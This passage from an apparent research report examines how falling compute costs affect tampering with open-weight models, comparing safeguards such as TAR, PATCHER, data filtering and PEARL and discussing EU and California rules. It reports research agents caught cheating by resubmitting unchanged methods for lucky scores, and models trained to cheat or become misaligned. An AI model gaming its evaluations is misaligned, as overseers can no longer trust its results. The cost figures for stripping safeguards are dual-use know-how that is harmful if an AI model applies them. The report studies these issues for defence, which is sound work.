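A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap. They combined the tests for each fault with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score 30%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one test would score zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

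For all ten faults, the top method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In a further experiment, groups of 12 agents worked for a week each on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten faults together.

A complete search would cost about $1,500, not counting the tests and the agents that reviewed the code. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960. Trying 150 methods, roughly the number the agents scored for each fault, would add about $520 at the late-November H200 price of $6.88 an hour. Once someone has published a method, applying it to another small model costs about $3.50 in computing.

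Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who covered seven of the faults and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, it shows that a group without such researchers could find useful methods.

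The agents needed supervision, as monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues also found that gains on a single test did not carry over to others. A group could presumably reverse the scoring and have agents make a model more deceptive, though the study did not try this. With either scoring, the agents can change only what the tests measure.

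### What three budgets could buy

This table compares an individual with $1,000, a small team with $100,000, and a company or well-funded group with $5 million. It assumes that each spends its whole budget renting H100s at $2.74 an hour. The 2030 column uses the forecast that the cost of achieving a given result will fall about 80-fold by October 2030, with a range from threefold to 2,100-fold. For example, $1,000 in 2030 would pay for training that costs about $81,000 today.

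| Budget | GPU-hours today | Plausible training today | Today's price of what the budget could buy in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 365 | Narrow reasoning training for a model of up to about 30B parameters, or dozens of small changes to behaviour | $81,000 ($3,000 to $2.1 million): several search agents |
| $100,000 | 36,500 | Reasoning training for one 32B base model, or about 20 small search agents | $8 million ($300,000 to $210 million): broad reasoning training for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters |
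| $5 million | 1.8 million | Broad reasoning training for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, with several attempts | $400 million ($15 million to $11 billion): long agent training on the largest open models |

Today, $1,000 would pay for about 40 runs like PocketRL-27B, and $5 million would pay for nine like MiniMax-M1. If costs follow the central forecast, $100,000 would cover about 15 runs like M1 by 2030. In the case where costs fall slowest, it would cover a run like R1-Zero but not one like M1.

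The upper ends of the 2030 ranges need particular caution. The forecast estimates the cost of repeating a fixed result, so it does not mean that $5 million will buy whatever a laboratory could achieve with $11 billion today. Performance ceilings and the cost of failed attempts also limit what a group can achieve with its money.

What a group can do depends as much on the model it chooses as on its budget. At Thinking Machines' prices, generating and training on one 29,000-token software-engineering rollout with Kimi-K3.1-Pro costs about $1.65, not counting prompts. The individual's budget would pay for about 600 such rollouts, the small team's for about 60,000, and the largest group's for about 3 million. With around 1,000 rollouts per step, that is less than one full step for the individual, about 60 steps for the small team, and about 3,000 for the largest group.

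Falling costs may matter most to people with the fewest alternatives. In a theoretical model of open-weight releases, Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who can find a substitute for a model they cannot get, from opportunistic ones, who mostly cannot. The expected gain from a release is:

gain = usefulness × e^(−λt)

Here λ is the yearly rate at which an attacker would find a substitute anyway, and t is the number of years. At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, a release adds 39% of the model's usefulness after one year, because these attackers would probably have found a substitute by then. For an opportunistic attacker with a rate near zero, the release adds almost all of the model's usefulness.

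A group with $5 million can already afford most published types of RL run, so a lower price mainly lets it make more attempts. For an individual with $1,000, a lower price makes new kinds of training affordable. Whether that person could use them depends on what else the training requires.

### When computing is still the limit

Long tasks are expensive because each attempt uses many tokens. In AISI's simulated network attacks, one attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. A training step with 768 such attempts, the standard batch in the ScaleRL study, would cost about $35,000. A hundred steps would cost $3.5 million, excluding the training itself. Only the largest of the three budgets could cover that today, but under the central forecast the price would fall to about $44,000 by 2030.

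The same number of tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the hundred steps would cost about $91,000. But this cheaper model may learn less, because it performed much worse on the simulated attack and RL has little to reinforce when a model rarely succeeds.

That problem may partly explain why more training did so little for gpt-oss in 2025, and newer models may respond differently. If a model completes a task once in ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did, about 57% of groups of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures, which provides a training signal for RL. The 2025 cybersecurity result is therefore weak evidence about what the same training would do for a model released in late 2026.

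### Data and rewards

Cheaper computing does not lower the price of expert data. Zhu and Kang assumed that a specialist charges $100 for each training example. At that price, $1,000 buys ten examples and $100,000 buys a thousand, both far fewer than MiniMax used for M1. Public tasks are free, but they mostly cover subjects that many people want models to learn. Wallace and colleagues note that preparing some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

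A group may need less data if it wants to change only the model's disposition. Chen and colleagues had agents train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples, and it came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. That is a hundredth to a thousandth of the data used in published safety training for open models, though the result doesn't show how the model does on other faults.

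RL also requires a way to score the model's outputs, which makes cheap RL more useful for hacking than for biology. A program can check whether software works or whether an attack on a test machine succeeded, but not whether a written laboratory procedure would work in practice. A model used as a judge can assess only whether the procedure looks right, and if it judges wrongly, RL would teach the model being trained to write convincing errors.

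### Expertise from AI agents

AI agents can fill in for some of the engineers and researchers a small group lacks. At the rates Chen and colleagues paid, $1,000 buys 250 hours of an agent's time but less than seven hours of an experienced researcher's. Agents can also search for cheaper training methods, as Chung and Du's agent did for PocketRL. Agents could therefore reduce large laboratories' advantages in both expertise and computing.

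Agents are much less reliable when success is hard to measure. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, and Mantell and Stewart report that none could consistently meet Epoch's standards. The best closed models did well on coding and data analysis but poorly at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents' research on such tasks can contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A small group without an expert would be especially likely to miss these errors.

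The companies behind the best closed models can also refuse a harmful group's requests or close its account. The group may then have to rely on open models, which struggled even with well-defined tasks in Epoch AI's tests. This would probably only delay the group. If open models stay three to seven months behind closed ones, an open model should be able to do the work of the Claude Opus 4.8 agents by early 2027, if none can already.

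### Running the finished model

Training is a one-off expense, but a group has to pay every time it runs the model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this recurring cost makes open-weight models less valuable to their users, and less dangerous, if good results require a lot of computation each time the model runs.

Running a very large model privately is expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Import AI, 2026), and the chips needed to hold a model of that size cost about $110 an hour. At that rate, $1,000 would last nine hours, $100,000 would last 38 days, and $5 million would last about five years.

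Most users do not need their own copy, however, because they can pay a hosting company by the token. A very long attempt with GLM-5.2 costs $46 by AISI's figure, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched. Ord's argument therefore applies best to people who need privacy or who have altered the weights in a way no hosting company would accept. It also weakens as smaller models improve.

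### Work outside the computer

Making a biological weapon requires physical work that a language model cannot do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

The trial suggests that a model that scores well on written biology tests may still give a beginner only limited help in the lab. It does not rule out a smaller benefit, and the models used were from about the same time as gpt-oss. It also does not show what a newer model could do for a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills and may need help with only one difficult step.

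Hacking has no equivalent barrier, since an attacker can carry out the whole task on a computer. However, AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and do not penalise an attacker for setting off alarms. Someone who trained a model on similar networks would still have to find out whether its skills worked against a company that monitors for intruders.

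## Can safeguards be built to outlast falling costs?

Developers can make a safeguard much harder to undo, but no published method is known to keep the cost of undoing it high for years. The most durable safeguard tested on a language model of useful size withstood further training that costs about $25 to $200. For the cost to stay above $10,000 for three years, a safeguard would probably have to cost at least $17,000 to undo today, and perhaps far more. Safeguards on very large models may come closer to that figure than those on small ones, because each step of training a larger model costs more.

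### Training against simulated attacks

TAR, which gave only partial protection in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, prepares a model for tampering by simulating it. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. At each training step, the developer attacks a copy of the model with 64 steps of harmful training, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. The training minimises a total with two parts:

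total loss = a × loss after simulated attacks + b × loss on ordinary material

The first part is low if the attacked copy still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and the second is low if the model keeps its general abilities. The developer chooses a and b to balance the two aims.

At first, the team tried to maximize the simulated attacker's prediction errors, but the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Training the model instead to stay as uncertain as possible about the next token eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step.

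The team then tried up to 26 kinds of attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, usually running each for 500 steps. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but are not hazardous themselves, and guessing would score 25%. RMU is an unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

| Subject | Score with no defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
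|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR was far more durable than RMU, but the model scored an average of 10.6 points lower on general knowledge. TAR protected refusals much less well. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR was also less reliable against some kinds of training it had not simulated.

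Simulating longer attacks could help, but TAR needs a new simulation for every update, so the compute required grows quickly. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which needs less compute. It runs one attack of 300 steps, records the total change in the weights, and reuses that change for up to 1,000 defensive updates. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

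On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, PATCHER cut the success rate of harmful requests after tampering from 56% to 18%. TAR's rate was 91%, worse than that of ordinary safety training. But when the attacker's data came from a different source, PATCHER's rate was as high as 71%, against 76% for ordinary safety training. PATCHER also protected the model less as the attacker used more data, and simulating attacks much longer than 300 steps added little protection. Simulated attacks therefore seem to protect a model mainly against real attacks that resemble them.

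### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data of several 6.9-billion-parameter models. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents and, in the strictest version, discarded all of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents so that the team could keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

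The team then trained the filtered models on biology text for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Training on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

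Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking resisted using it, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both trained the model further and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such an attacker already has the documents, so the model may add little.

Filtering also seems to limit what a model knows better than how it behaves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from earlier studies that filtering can durably limit a model's knowledge of a whole field of science, but not its tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests. Results vary even for knowledge, and OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data had little effect. It is unclear whether filtering could limit hacking skills, because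 attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

More precise filters can remove more of the target knowledge with less damage to related subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These figures measure how much knowledge the model lacks, not the cost of restoring it. Token filtering was about ten times as robust as unlearning against further training meant to restore the knowledge.

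Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical documents the filter had removed. They counted how many tokens of medical text each model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.03 billion parameters, the model needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, after filtering with suppression. Adding suppression caused almost no loss of general ability.

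However, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the model. The gain was also less clear on medical questions, where the suppressed model did about as badly as a model with token filtering alone by the end of the longest attacks.

### Does suppression by RL last longer?

Because filtering has little effect on behaviour, developers still need a durable way to remove unwanted behaviour from a finished model. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with RL for this purpose. They first trained some models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer, and trained others on insecure code, which caused emergent misalignment.

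The team suppressed each fault, then trained the model further to see whether the fault returned. Besides fine-tuning and ordinary GRPO, they tested PEARL, their own variant of GRPO. In ordinary RL, a model that already behaves fairly well seldom starts a bad answer, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. PEARL starts some rollouts partway through a bad answer saved from the faulty model and rewards the model for changing course.

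The table gives results for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model. The cheating figures are the share of questions where the model answered correctly without the hint but gave the planted wrong answer with it. The broad misalignment figures are the share of answers that a judging model rated as misaligned.

| Fault | Further training | Fine-tuning | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | None | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
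| Cheating | 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Cheating | 2,000 examples of cheating | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
| Broad misalignment | None | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Broad misalignment | 18,000 examples of insecure code | 14.8% | 6.3% | 1.7% |

PEARL suppressed both cheating and broad misalignment for the longest. Ordinary GRPO outlasted fine-tuning on broad misalignment but not on cheating, so using RL was not enough to make suppression last. PEARL also beat GRPO when both used 24 rollouts per prompt, so the extra rollouts do not explain its advantage.

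The results were different for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Without a round of fine-tuning first, GRPO failed to suppress cheating and lowered the model's accuracy. After 2,000 examples of cheating, fine-tuning had lasted better than PEARL. He and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning works well when a fault has a single known trigger, because the developer can write examples that target it.

These tests involved little further training. At 500 tokens per example, training a 20-billion-parameter model on all 18,000 examples would cost about $2. PEARL is therefore promising against accidental damage, but nobody has shown that it would stop someone with even $100 to spend. A malicious developer could also use it, as He and colleagues warn, to make a harmful behavior harder to remove.

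### What the tests cost in dollars

Researchers usually report tamper resistance in training steps or tokens, which makes it hard to see how little computing many tests use. The longest attack in Deep Ignorance trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, that took about 1.3 × 10^19 operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak rate of about 10^15 operations per second would take roughly nine hours to do this, at a cost of about $25 if it rents for $2.74 an hour.

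An essay on AI and biological risk puts the cost at about $200 without showing the calculation. The most likely explanation is that the figure includes more runs at a higher hourly price. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret this as the total for all four training runs. Two runs used LoRA, which needs less computing, so Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full run took about ten hours.

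| Calculation | GPU-hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, from the number of operations | 9 (H100) | $2.74 | $25 |
| One run, estimated by Maiwald and colleagues | 10 (H200) | $5 | $50 |
| All four runs | 34 (H200) | $5 | $170 |
| All four runs at the late-November 2026 price | 34 (H200) | $6.88 | $234 |

Most of the eightfold gap disappears if the $200 covers all four runs, which together took nearly four times as many GPU-hours as the estimate for one. The higher hourly price accounts for the remaining factor of about two. The $200 figure is still useful because it allows for failed attempts, and an attacker may not find good settings on the first try.

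The same calculation gives costs for other defences, again at 40% of peak speed and $2.74 an hour. The TAR figure assumes that each of its 500 steps covered as much text as a step in the Deep Ignorance tests.

| Defence | Parameters | Tokens in the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering with suppression (DETER) | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | 2 cents |
| TAR | 8 billion | 15 million | $1.40 |
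| Filtering (Deep Ignorance) | 6.9 billion | 305 million | $25 |

The models and tests differ, so the costs in the table can't be used to rank the methods. Glarou and Jaggi stopped once their model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same small size, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of specific facts. Still, every cost is within an individual's budget.

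### How strong would a safeguard have to be?

The same essay models how long a safeguard could price out an attacker as computing costs fall. If the attacker has a fixed budget, the safeguard must cost this much to undo today:

required cost today = budget × (yearly fall in cost)^years

In the essay's example, an attacker has $10,000 and the safeguard must hold for three years, to give governments and companies time to prepare other defences. Multiplying Epoch AI's threefold yearly gain from better algorithms by a 1.4-fold yearly gain in hardware performance per dollar gives a 4.2-fold fall in costs each year. Costs would then fall 74-fold over three years, so undoing the safeguard would have to cost about $740,000 today. If only hardware improves, it would have to cost about $27,000.

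The 4.2-fold rate probably overstates how quickly costs fall for an attacker who wants to alter a particular model. The threefold gain from algorithms comes from research on pretraining, and a better pretraining method doesn't change a model already on the attacker's computer, which still has the same number of parameters to update. Only cheaper computing or better ways of altering a finished model would reduce the attacker's cost.

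The central forecast was that the cost of computing would fall by a factor of 1.2 each year for the rest of the decade, but even this hardware estimate is uncertain because GPU rental prices rose in 2026. RL methods were forecast to improve faster, but much of that progress comes from generating rollouts more cheaply, which does not help an attacker who uses supervised fine-tuning.

| Yearly change in the cost of undoing the safeguard | Assumption | Required cost today | Compared with $200 |
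|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 1.35-fold | Rents keep rising as in early 2026 | $4,100 | 20 times |
| Falls 1.2-fold | Computing gets cheaper, methods do not improve | $17,000 | 86 times |
| Falls 1.4-fold | The essay's hardware-only case | $27,000 | 137 times |
| Falls 3-fold | The central forecast for RL | $270,000 | 1,350 times |
| Falls 4.2-fold | The essay's combined case | $740,000 | 3,700 times |

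The second and third rows are the most plausible for a released model and an attacker who uses fine-tuning. The fourth row would be more relevant if RL became the best way to restore a missing skill. Deep Ignorance falls short in every row, even with the $200 estimate.

Attackers do not have to stay with the same model, however. What matters to them is the cheapest route to the ability they want:

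effective cost = the lowest of the costs of altering the safeguarded model, altering a similar model with weaker safeguards, and training a new model

Progress in pretraining does reduce the second and third of these costs. By late 2026, open models were matching closed ones after roughly three to seven months, so three years is ample time for another developer to release an equally capable model. If that developer does not filter its data, the attacker can use the new model instead and avoid the first model's safeguard.

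A newer model may be cheaper to alter than an older one with the same performance and safeguard, because it can be smaller. If pretraining efficiency triples each year, matching the older model's performance after three years takes 1/27 as much pretraining compute. If developers keep the number of training tokens in proportion to the number of parameters, the newer model needs about a fifth as many parameters. An attack that used the same number of tokens would then take about a fifth as much compute.

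The 1.2-fold or 1.4-fold rate therefore applies to a single model, while an attacker who is free to choose among models would face something closer to the 4.2-fold rate. Lasting protection depends on most developers of capable open models using similar safeguards.

### Does protection grow with model size?

The most dangerous open models are likely to be much larger than 7 billion parameters. The essay's rule for estimating the cost of undoing their safeguards is:

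C = C0 × (N / N0)^k

C0 is the known cost of altering a model with N0 parameters, and C is the cost for a model with N parameters. If k is 1, a model ten times larger costs ten times as much to alter. This happens when an attacker needs the same number of tokens for both models, because each token takes ten times as many operations in the larger one. The value of k is greater than 1 if larger models need more tokens, and less than 1 if they learn the missing material from fewer.

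Rearranging the rule gives the k that a safeguard would need:

k = log(required cost / C0) / log(N / N0)

The following table uses this formula with an N0 of 7 billion parameters and the same goal of staying above $10,000 for three years.

| Cost to undo at 7B today | 70B, costs fall 1.4-fold a year | 70B, 4.2-fold | 700B, 1.4-fold | 700B, 4.2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
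| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The essay reports finding no published measurements of k, but suggests that k might be less than 1 because larger models learn from fewer examples. Two later studies allow rough estimates of k.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict proteins' amino-acid sequences much as language models predict text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, then measured how much compute it took to restore the missing ability through further training. It took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOP for the model with 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 for the one with 650 million, and 14 to 24 for the one with 3 billion. For the largest model, that is equivalent to 12 to 20 H100-hours, or $47 to $79 at the $4 an hour they assumed.

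| Safeguard | Model sizes | Estimated k | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering viral proteins, sequence prediction | 150M to 3B | 1.3 | Maiwald and colleagues |
| Filtering viral proteins, sequence prediction | 650M to 3B | 0.9 | Maiwald and colleagues |
| Filtering viral proteins, predicting effects of mutations | 650M to 3B | 1.3 | Maiwald and colleagues |
| Filtering medical documents | 113M to 1.03B | 0.9 | Glarou and Jaggi |
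| Filtering medical tokens | 113M to 1.03B | 1.2 | Glarou and Jaggi |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 113M to 1.03B | 0.9 | Glarou and Jaggi |
| Filtering with suppression (DETER) | 113M to 1.03B | 1.8 | Glarou and Jaggi |

These values come from the smallest and largest models in each size range, using the midpoint where a study gives a range of results. They are imprecise: for the protein models between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the sequence-prediction measurements are consistent with any k from about 0.7 to 1.2. Glarou and Jaggi also changed the strength of token filtering and suppression for their largest model.

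For filtering, a k of about 1 is a reasonable estimate. The cost then rises with model size mainly because larger models need more computing per token, not because they are harder to teach. If altering a 7-billion-parameter model costs $200, altering a 700-billion-parameter model would cost about $20,000. The cost for the larger model would stay above $10,000 for nearly four years if costs fell 1.2-fold a year, two years at 1.4-fold, and six months at 4.2-fold. If altering the smaller model costs $25 instead, altering the larger one would cost only $2,500, which is below $10,000 from the start.

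Training prices for very large models give similar results. At Thinking Machines' price for the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3.1-Pro, training on the 305 million tokens used in the Deep Ignorance attack would cost about $9,800, close to the prediction for k = 1 and a starting cost of $25. The company could refuse the job. Nobody has tested whether a filtered model of that size would need the same number of tokens.

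DETER is the only method in the table with a k well above 1, but it starts from a very low cost. If the trend continued, altering a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $40. The cost would reach $27,000 only at about 2.8 trillion parameters, 2,700 times larger than any model Glarou and Jaggi tested. A more useful next step would be to apply suppression to a model of about 7 billion parameters and repeat the Deep Ignorance tests. If the 20-fold gain carried over, the cost would rise from $25–$200 to $500–$4,000.

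### The ceiling set by training from scratch

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as their longest attack used. At the same speed and hourly price, pretraining one model would take roughly 16,000 H100-hours and cost $44,000.

No safeguard on such a model could meet the essay's $740,000 requirement, because an attacker could train the whole model for less. A safeguard could in principle meet the $27,000 requirement, but only if restoring the missing knowledge cost more than 60% as much as training the whole model. Restoring it actually cost about 0.06% as much, or between 0.25% and 0.42% for the 3-billion-parameter protein model.

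Larger models have a higher ceiling. If developers increase training tokens in proportion to parameters, a model with ten times as many parameters costs 100 times as much to pretrain. The ceiling therefore grows with the square of the parameter count (k = 2), and no safeguard's cost can grow faster than that indefinitely.

The ceiling also falls over time, and the 4.2-fold rate is appropriate here because better pretraining methods make new models cheaper to train. For example, the essay estimates that Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model of DNA, cost about $10 million to train. If costs fall 4.2-fold a year, training an equivalent model would cost less than $100,000 in just over three years. With hardware improvements alone, reaching that cost would take nearly 14 years.

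The practical ceiling may be even lower, because someone who wants one dangerous ability does not need everything else the original model learned. But training from scratch also requires collecting a huge dataset and running a much larger project, so the price of computing understates the difficulty.

### Data and expertise

The cost of data may protect a filtered model better than the cost of computing does. An attacker can remove refusals with a small set of examples, but restoring missing knowledge requires good material on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues note that the tests and harmless proxy documents for their research cost more than $200,000 to make. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and considerable expert time, and that truly dangerous material could be harder to obtain.

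If the data cost $50,000 and the computing only $25, cheaper GPUs would do little to help the attacker. The protein models are less reassuring, because Maiwald and colleagues restored the missing ability with sequences from the same public database that supplied the original training data.

The scarcity of training data also protects a model only until someone shares a suitable dataset. The first attacker may have to pay experts to help create it, but anyone who obtains it later pays only for the training.

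## What do falling costs change for model releases and regulation?

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them, so it has to consider what attackers will be able to afford for as long as the model is worth altering. Rules based on training compute help little, because some of the most worrying modifications use very little of it. Cloud companies and training services can stop some harmful projects, but people with their own hardware can avoid using these providers.

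### Testing a model against future attackers

Casper and colleagues write that OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that a developer can still slow a model's spread by halting downloads.

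A release test should therefore cover the training an attacker could afford near the end of the model's useful life. The formula for the required strength of a safeguard also gives a budget for this test:

test budget = attacker's budget × (yearly fall in cost)^(useful life in years)

A model's useful life to an attacker ends when another model offers the same ability more cheaply. Suppose the developer is worried about a small team with $100,000:

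| Case | Yearly fall in cost | Useful life of one year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising rents | 1.11-fold | $111,000 | $123,000 | $137,000 |
| Flat rents | 1.5-fold | $150,000 | $225,000 | $338,000 |
| Central forecast | 3-fold | $300,000 | $900,000 | $2.7 million |
| Fast progress | 4.1-fold | $410,000 | $1.7 million | $6.9 million |

With a useful life of two years, the central forecast gives a test budget of $900,000. A leading laboratory can afford that, but it is 1.7 times what MiniMax spent on training M1 with RL. Smaller developers might need a government institute to run the test or share its cost. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss assumed a seven-figure budget. By the same forecast, a $1 million test covers an attacker with about $111,000 two years later.

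The developer should spend this money on trying to add dangerous skills to the model. Removing refusals costs a few dollars, so the test can start from a version that no longer refuses.

Testing with a larger budget only partly accounts for future methods. Some improvements raise the performance ceiling, as the precision fix did in the ScaleRL study, and an older method cannot reach the new ceiling with extra compute. Future attackers may also have better data and more capable AI agents. The developer should leave a safety margin for these advances and repeat the test when methods improve. If a test after release goes badly, it would be too late to withdraw the model, but the developer could warn defenders and change the next release.

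Few developers report testing how well their models resist tampering. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported training it adversarially before release.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce serious risks, even if the weights are open. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent its first formal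 requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The usual indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) still gives the same figure.

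A modifier who cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^25 operations if that model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. On H100s running at 40% of their peak rate and renting for $2.74 an hour each, reaching these thresholds would cost about $6.3 million and $63,000 respectively. RL uses chips less efficiently, so the same number of operations would cost perhaps two to eight times as much.

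Most of the training that this reference has discussed falls far below one third:

| Further training | Share of the original training compute | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's RL for Composer 1.5 | More than 100% | Yes |
| DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero | 3.75% | No, about a ninth of the threshold |
| Longest attack on the filtered Deep Ignorance models | 0.06% | No, about 1/600 of the threshold |

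The comparison assumes that an outsider does the training, since a developer that trains its own model further is already the provider. An outsider would need about 900,000 GPU-hours to reach the threshold with DeepSeek's base model, compared with the 101,000 used to train R1-Zero.

Cheaper hardware brings more people under a rule with a threshold of a third of the original model's training compute, because more of them can afford that much. Better methods have the opposite effect, since they let people make the same change with less compute, which can put them below the threshold. If methods improve 2.5-fold a year, a change that takes a third of the original compute in late 2026 will take less than 1% in late 2030.

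It also matters which compute is counted. The European Commission excludes compute used to train a reward model or a teacher model for distillation. A group that trained a copy of a model with RL and then distilled it into the original might therefore have to count only the distillation, which took about a fiftieth as much compute as the RL in tests by Liu and colleagues.

The one-third figure is only an indicator, and a small modification could still count if it clearly changed the model's systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the figure more as a firm limit, and says it is high so that most people who adapt models avoid a provider's duties. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission can revise them.

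Even a much lower threshold would do little against an attacker. A provider is someone who places a model on the EU market, so a group that modifies a model and uses it in secret would normally not count as one. The rule is better suited to companies that sell or publish modified models.

It could also affect what the original developer has to test. The European Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the model's systemic risk. This seems to imply that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If regulators take that view, the developer of an open model with systemic risk might have to consider attacks costing millions of dollars.

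### Rules based on the kind of change

Lawmakers could instead base the rule on the type of modification. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) cites a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that treats jailbreaking, major fine-tuning and RL from human or AI feedback as substantial modifications, regardless of how much compute they use.

The proposal would cover cheap removal of safeguards, but also a great deal of harmless work. A researcher who used a judging model to make a small model less deceptive could take on the same duties as a company that made a model more dangerous. The proposal's list, as cited, also omits RL with verifiable rewards, the main kind of RL for improving models' skills in mathematics, coding and hacking. A rule based on measured changes in dangerous abilities would fit the risk better, but someone would have to pay for the tests.

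### How California counts later training

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with much more compute. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

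Commentators disagree about whether someone who modifies another company's model must count the compute used to train the original under SB 53. *More on SB 53*, a blog post from before the bill passed, argues that such a person has no duties under the bill. A reader replied that the total includes the original training run, so the bill could cover someone who makes a small modification to a very large model.

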